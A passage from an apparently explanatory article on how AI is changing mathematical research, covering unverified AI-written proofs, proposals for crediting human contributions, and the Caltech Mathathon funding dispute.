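AI may also answer the routine questions. Bloom hoped this would leave a core of interesting, difficult Erdős problems. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects people to supply new theories while AI handles technical details, a category Deng expects to keep expanding. Although optimistic about AI in mathematics, Deng also signed the declaration objecting to how companies use it.

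Tsimerman doubts that theory-building will remain exclusively human work. He notes that sceptics first said AI would never do mathematics, then that it would never do research mathematics. If he is right, the division of labour in which humans develop the concepts will be temporary. People could still do mathematics for understanding or pleasure, as van Doorn does, but it would be harder to justify paying as many of them.

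Amateurs are already taking part in mathematical research. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, and Liam Price, who dropped out of college, are co-authors with Tao and other established mathematicians on a paper about one of the more significant Erdős problems. But Price says he can't verify the solutions he gets from AI. Bloom complains about papers of 100 to 200 pages that nobody has read, in which AI wrote the proof, checked it and wrote the text.

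Checkable goals make it easier for experts to assess work by amateurs. Experts can check an elliptic curve with 32 independent points, or a polynomial with a given Galois group, in almost no time, but a 200-page proof in ordinary language may take them weeks. If mathematics is to include many more people who use AI, scoreboards and formal proofs are probably the fairest way to handle their work. However, newcomers will then mostly work on questions whose answers can be checked in these ways.

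The loss therefore seems to come less from pursuing checkable goals than from stopping once the check passes. The unit distance problem led to new mathematics because people kept working after they had the answer. As Tao argued in a lecture in July 2026, mathematicians rarely had to choose between their goals in the past, because solving a hard problem usually also improved understanding. Now that AI can solve problems on its own, they have to decide how much they value solutions and how much they value understanding.

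### Changing the goal

Guo proposes that reviewers, when judging a paper as a human contribution, give no credit for anything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Credit could still go to the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept or the organization of a theory. This would reward the work that Bessis considers undervalued. The rule would be hard to apply, though, because reviewers would have to know what AI can reproduce, which changes with every new model, so the same result might be judged differently a few months later. It could also discourage students from learning skills that they need before they can form good concepts.

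Students at Caltech changed the goal in another way, with a contest to solve open conjectures and build new theories. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column, a few undergraduates asked Anthropic in August 2026 for $1 million in computing credits so they could spend 40 hours trying to solve open problems with AI. Anthropic agreed, and OpenAI pledged the same amount. The students then announced the Caltech Mathathon, in which 100 teams would compete.

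Tasmin Chu, a graduate student, drafted an open letter against the event, and several thousand people signed it. They worried that AI companies would take credit for the students' efforts and that the event would produce a lot of poor mathematics. Sergei Gukov and Tao brought the two sides together. Mayla Ward, a graduate student who had signed the letter, suggested looking for new proofs of old results, and the organizers agreed.

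OpenAI dropped its sponsorship as the discussions began, and Anthropic and the organizers soon agreed to part ways. A nonprofit led by Tao and the trading firm XTX Markets took over the funding. Quanta Magazine doesn't give the companies' reasons, so their departures don't prove that they would only pay for open problems.

Under the new format, which the organizers planned for mid-November, teams get 40 hours to work on problems from a public list. Some teams then spend two months revising and writing up their results with mentors. Brian Zhao, one of the organizers, has been collecting proofs that are long and hard to understand. One fills an entire 1963 issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*, more than 250 pages.

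For a theorem like that, another correct proof adds little unless it is clearer than the old one. Lean could confirm that a new proof is valid, and a program could count its lines, but the shortest proof isn't always the easiest to understand, so the organizers need people to read the entries and decide which ones explain the theorem better.
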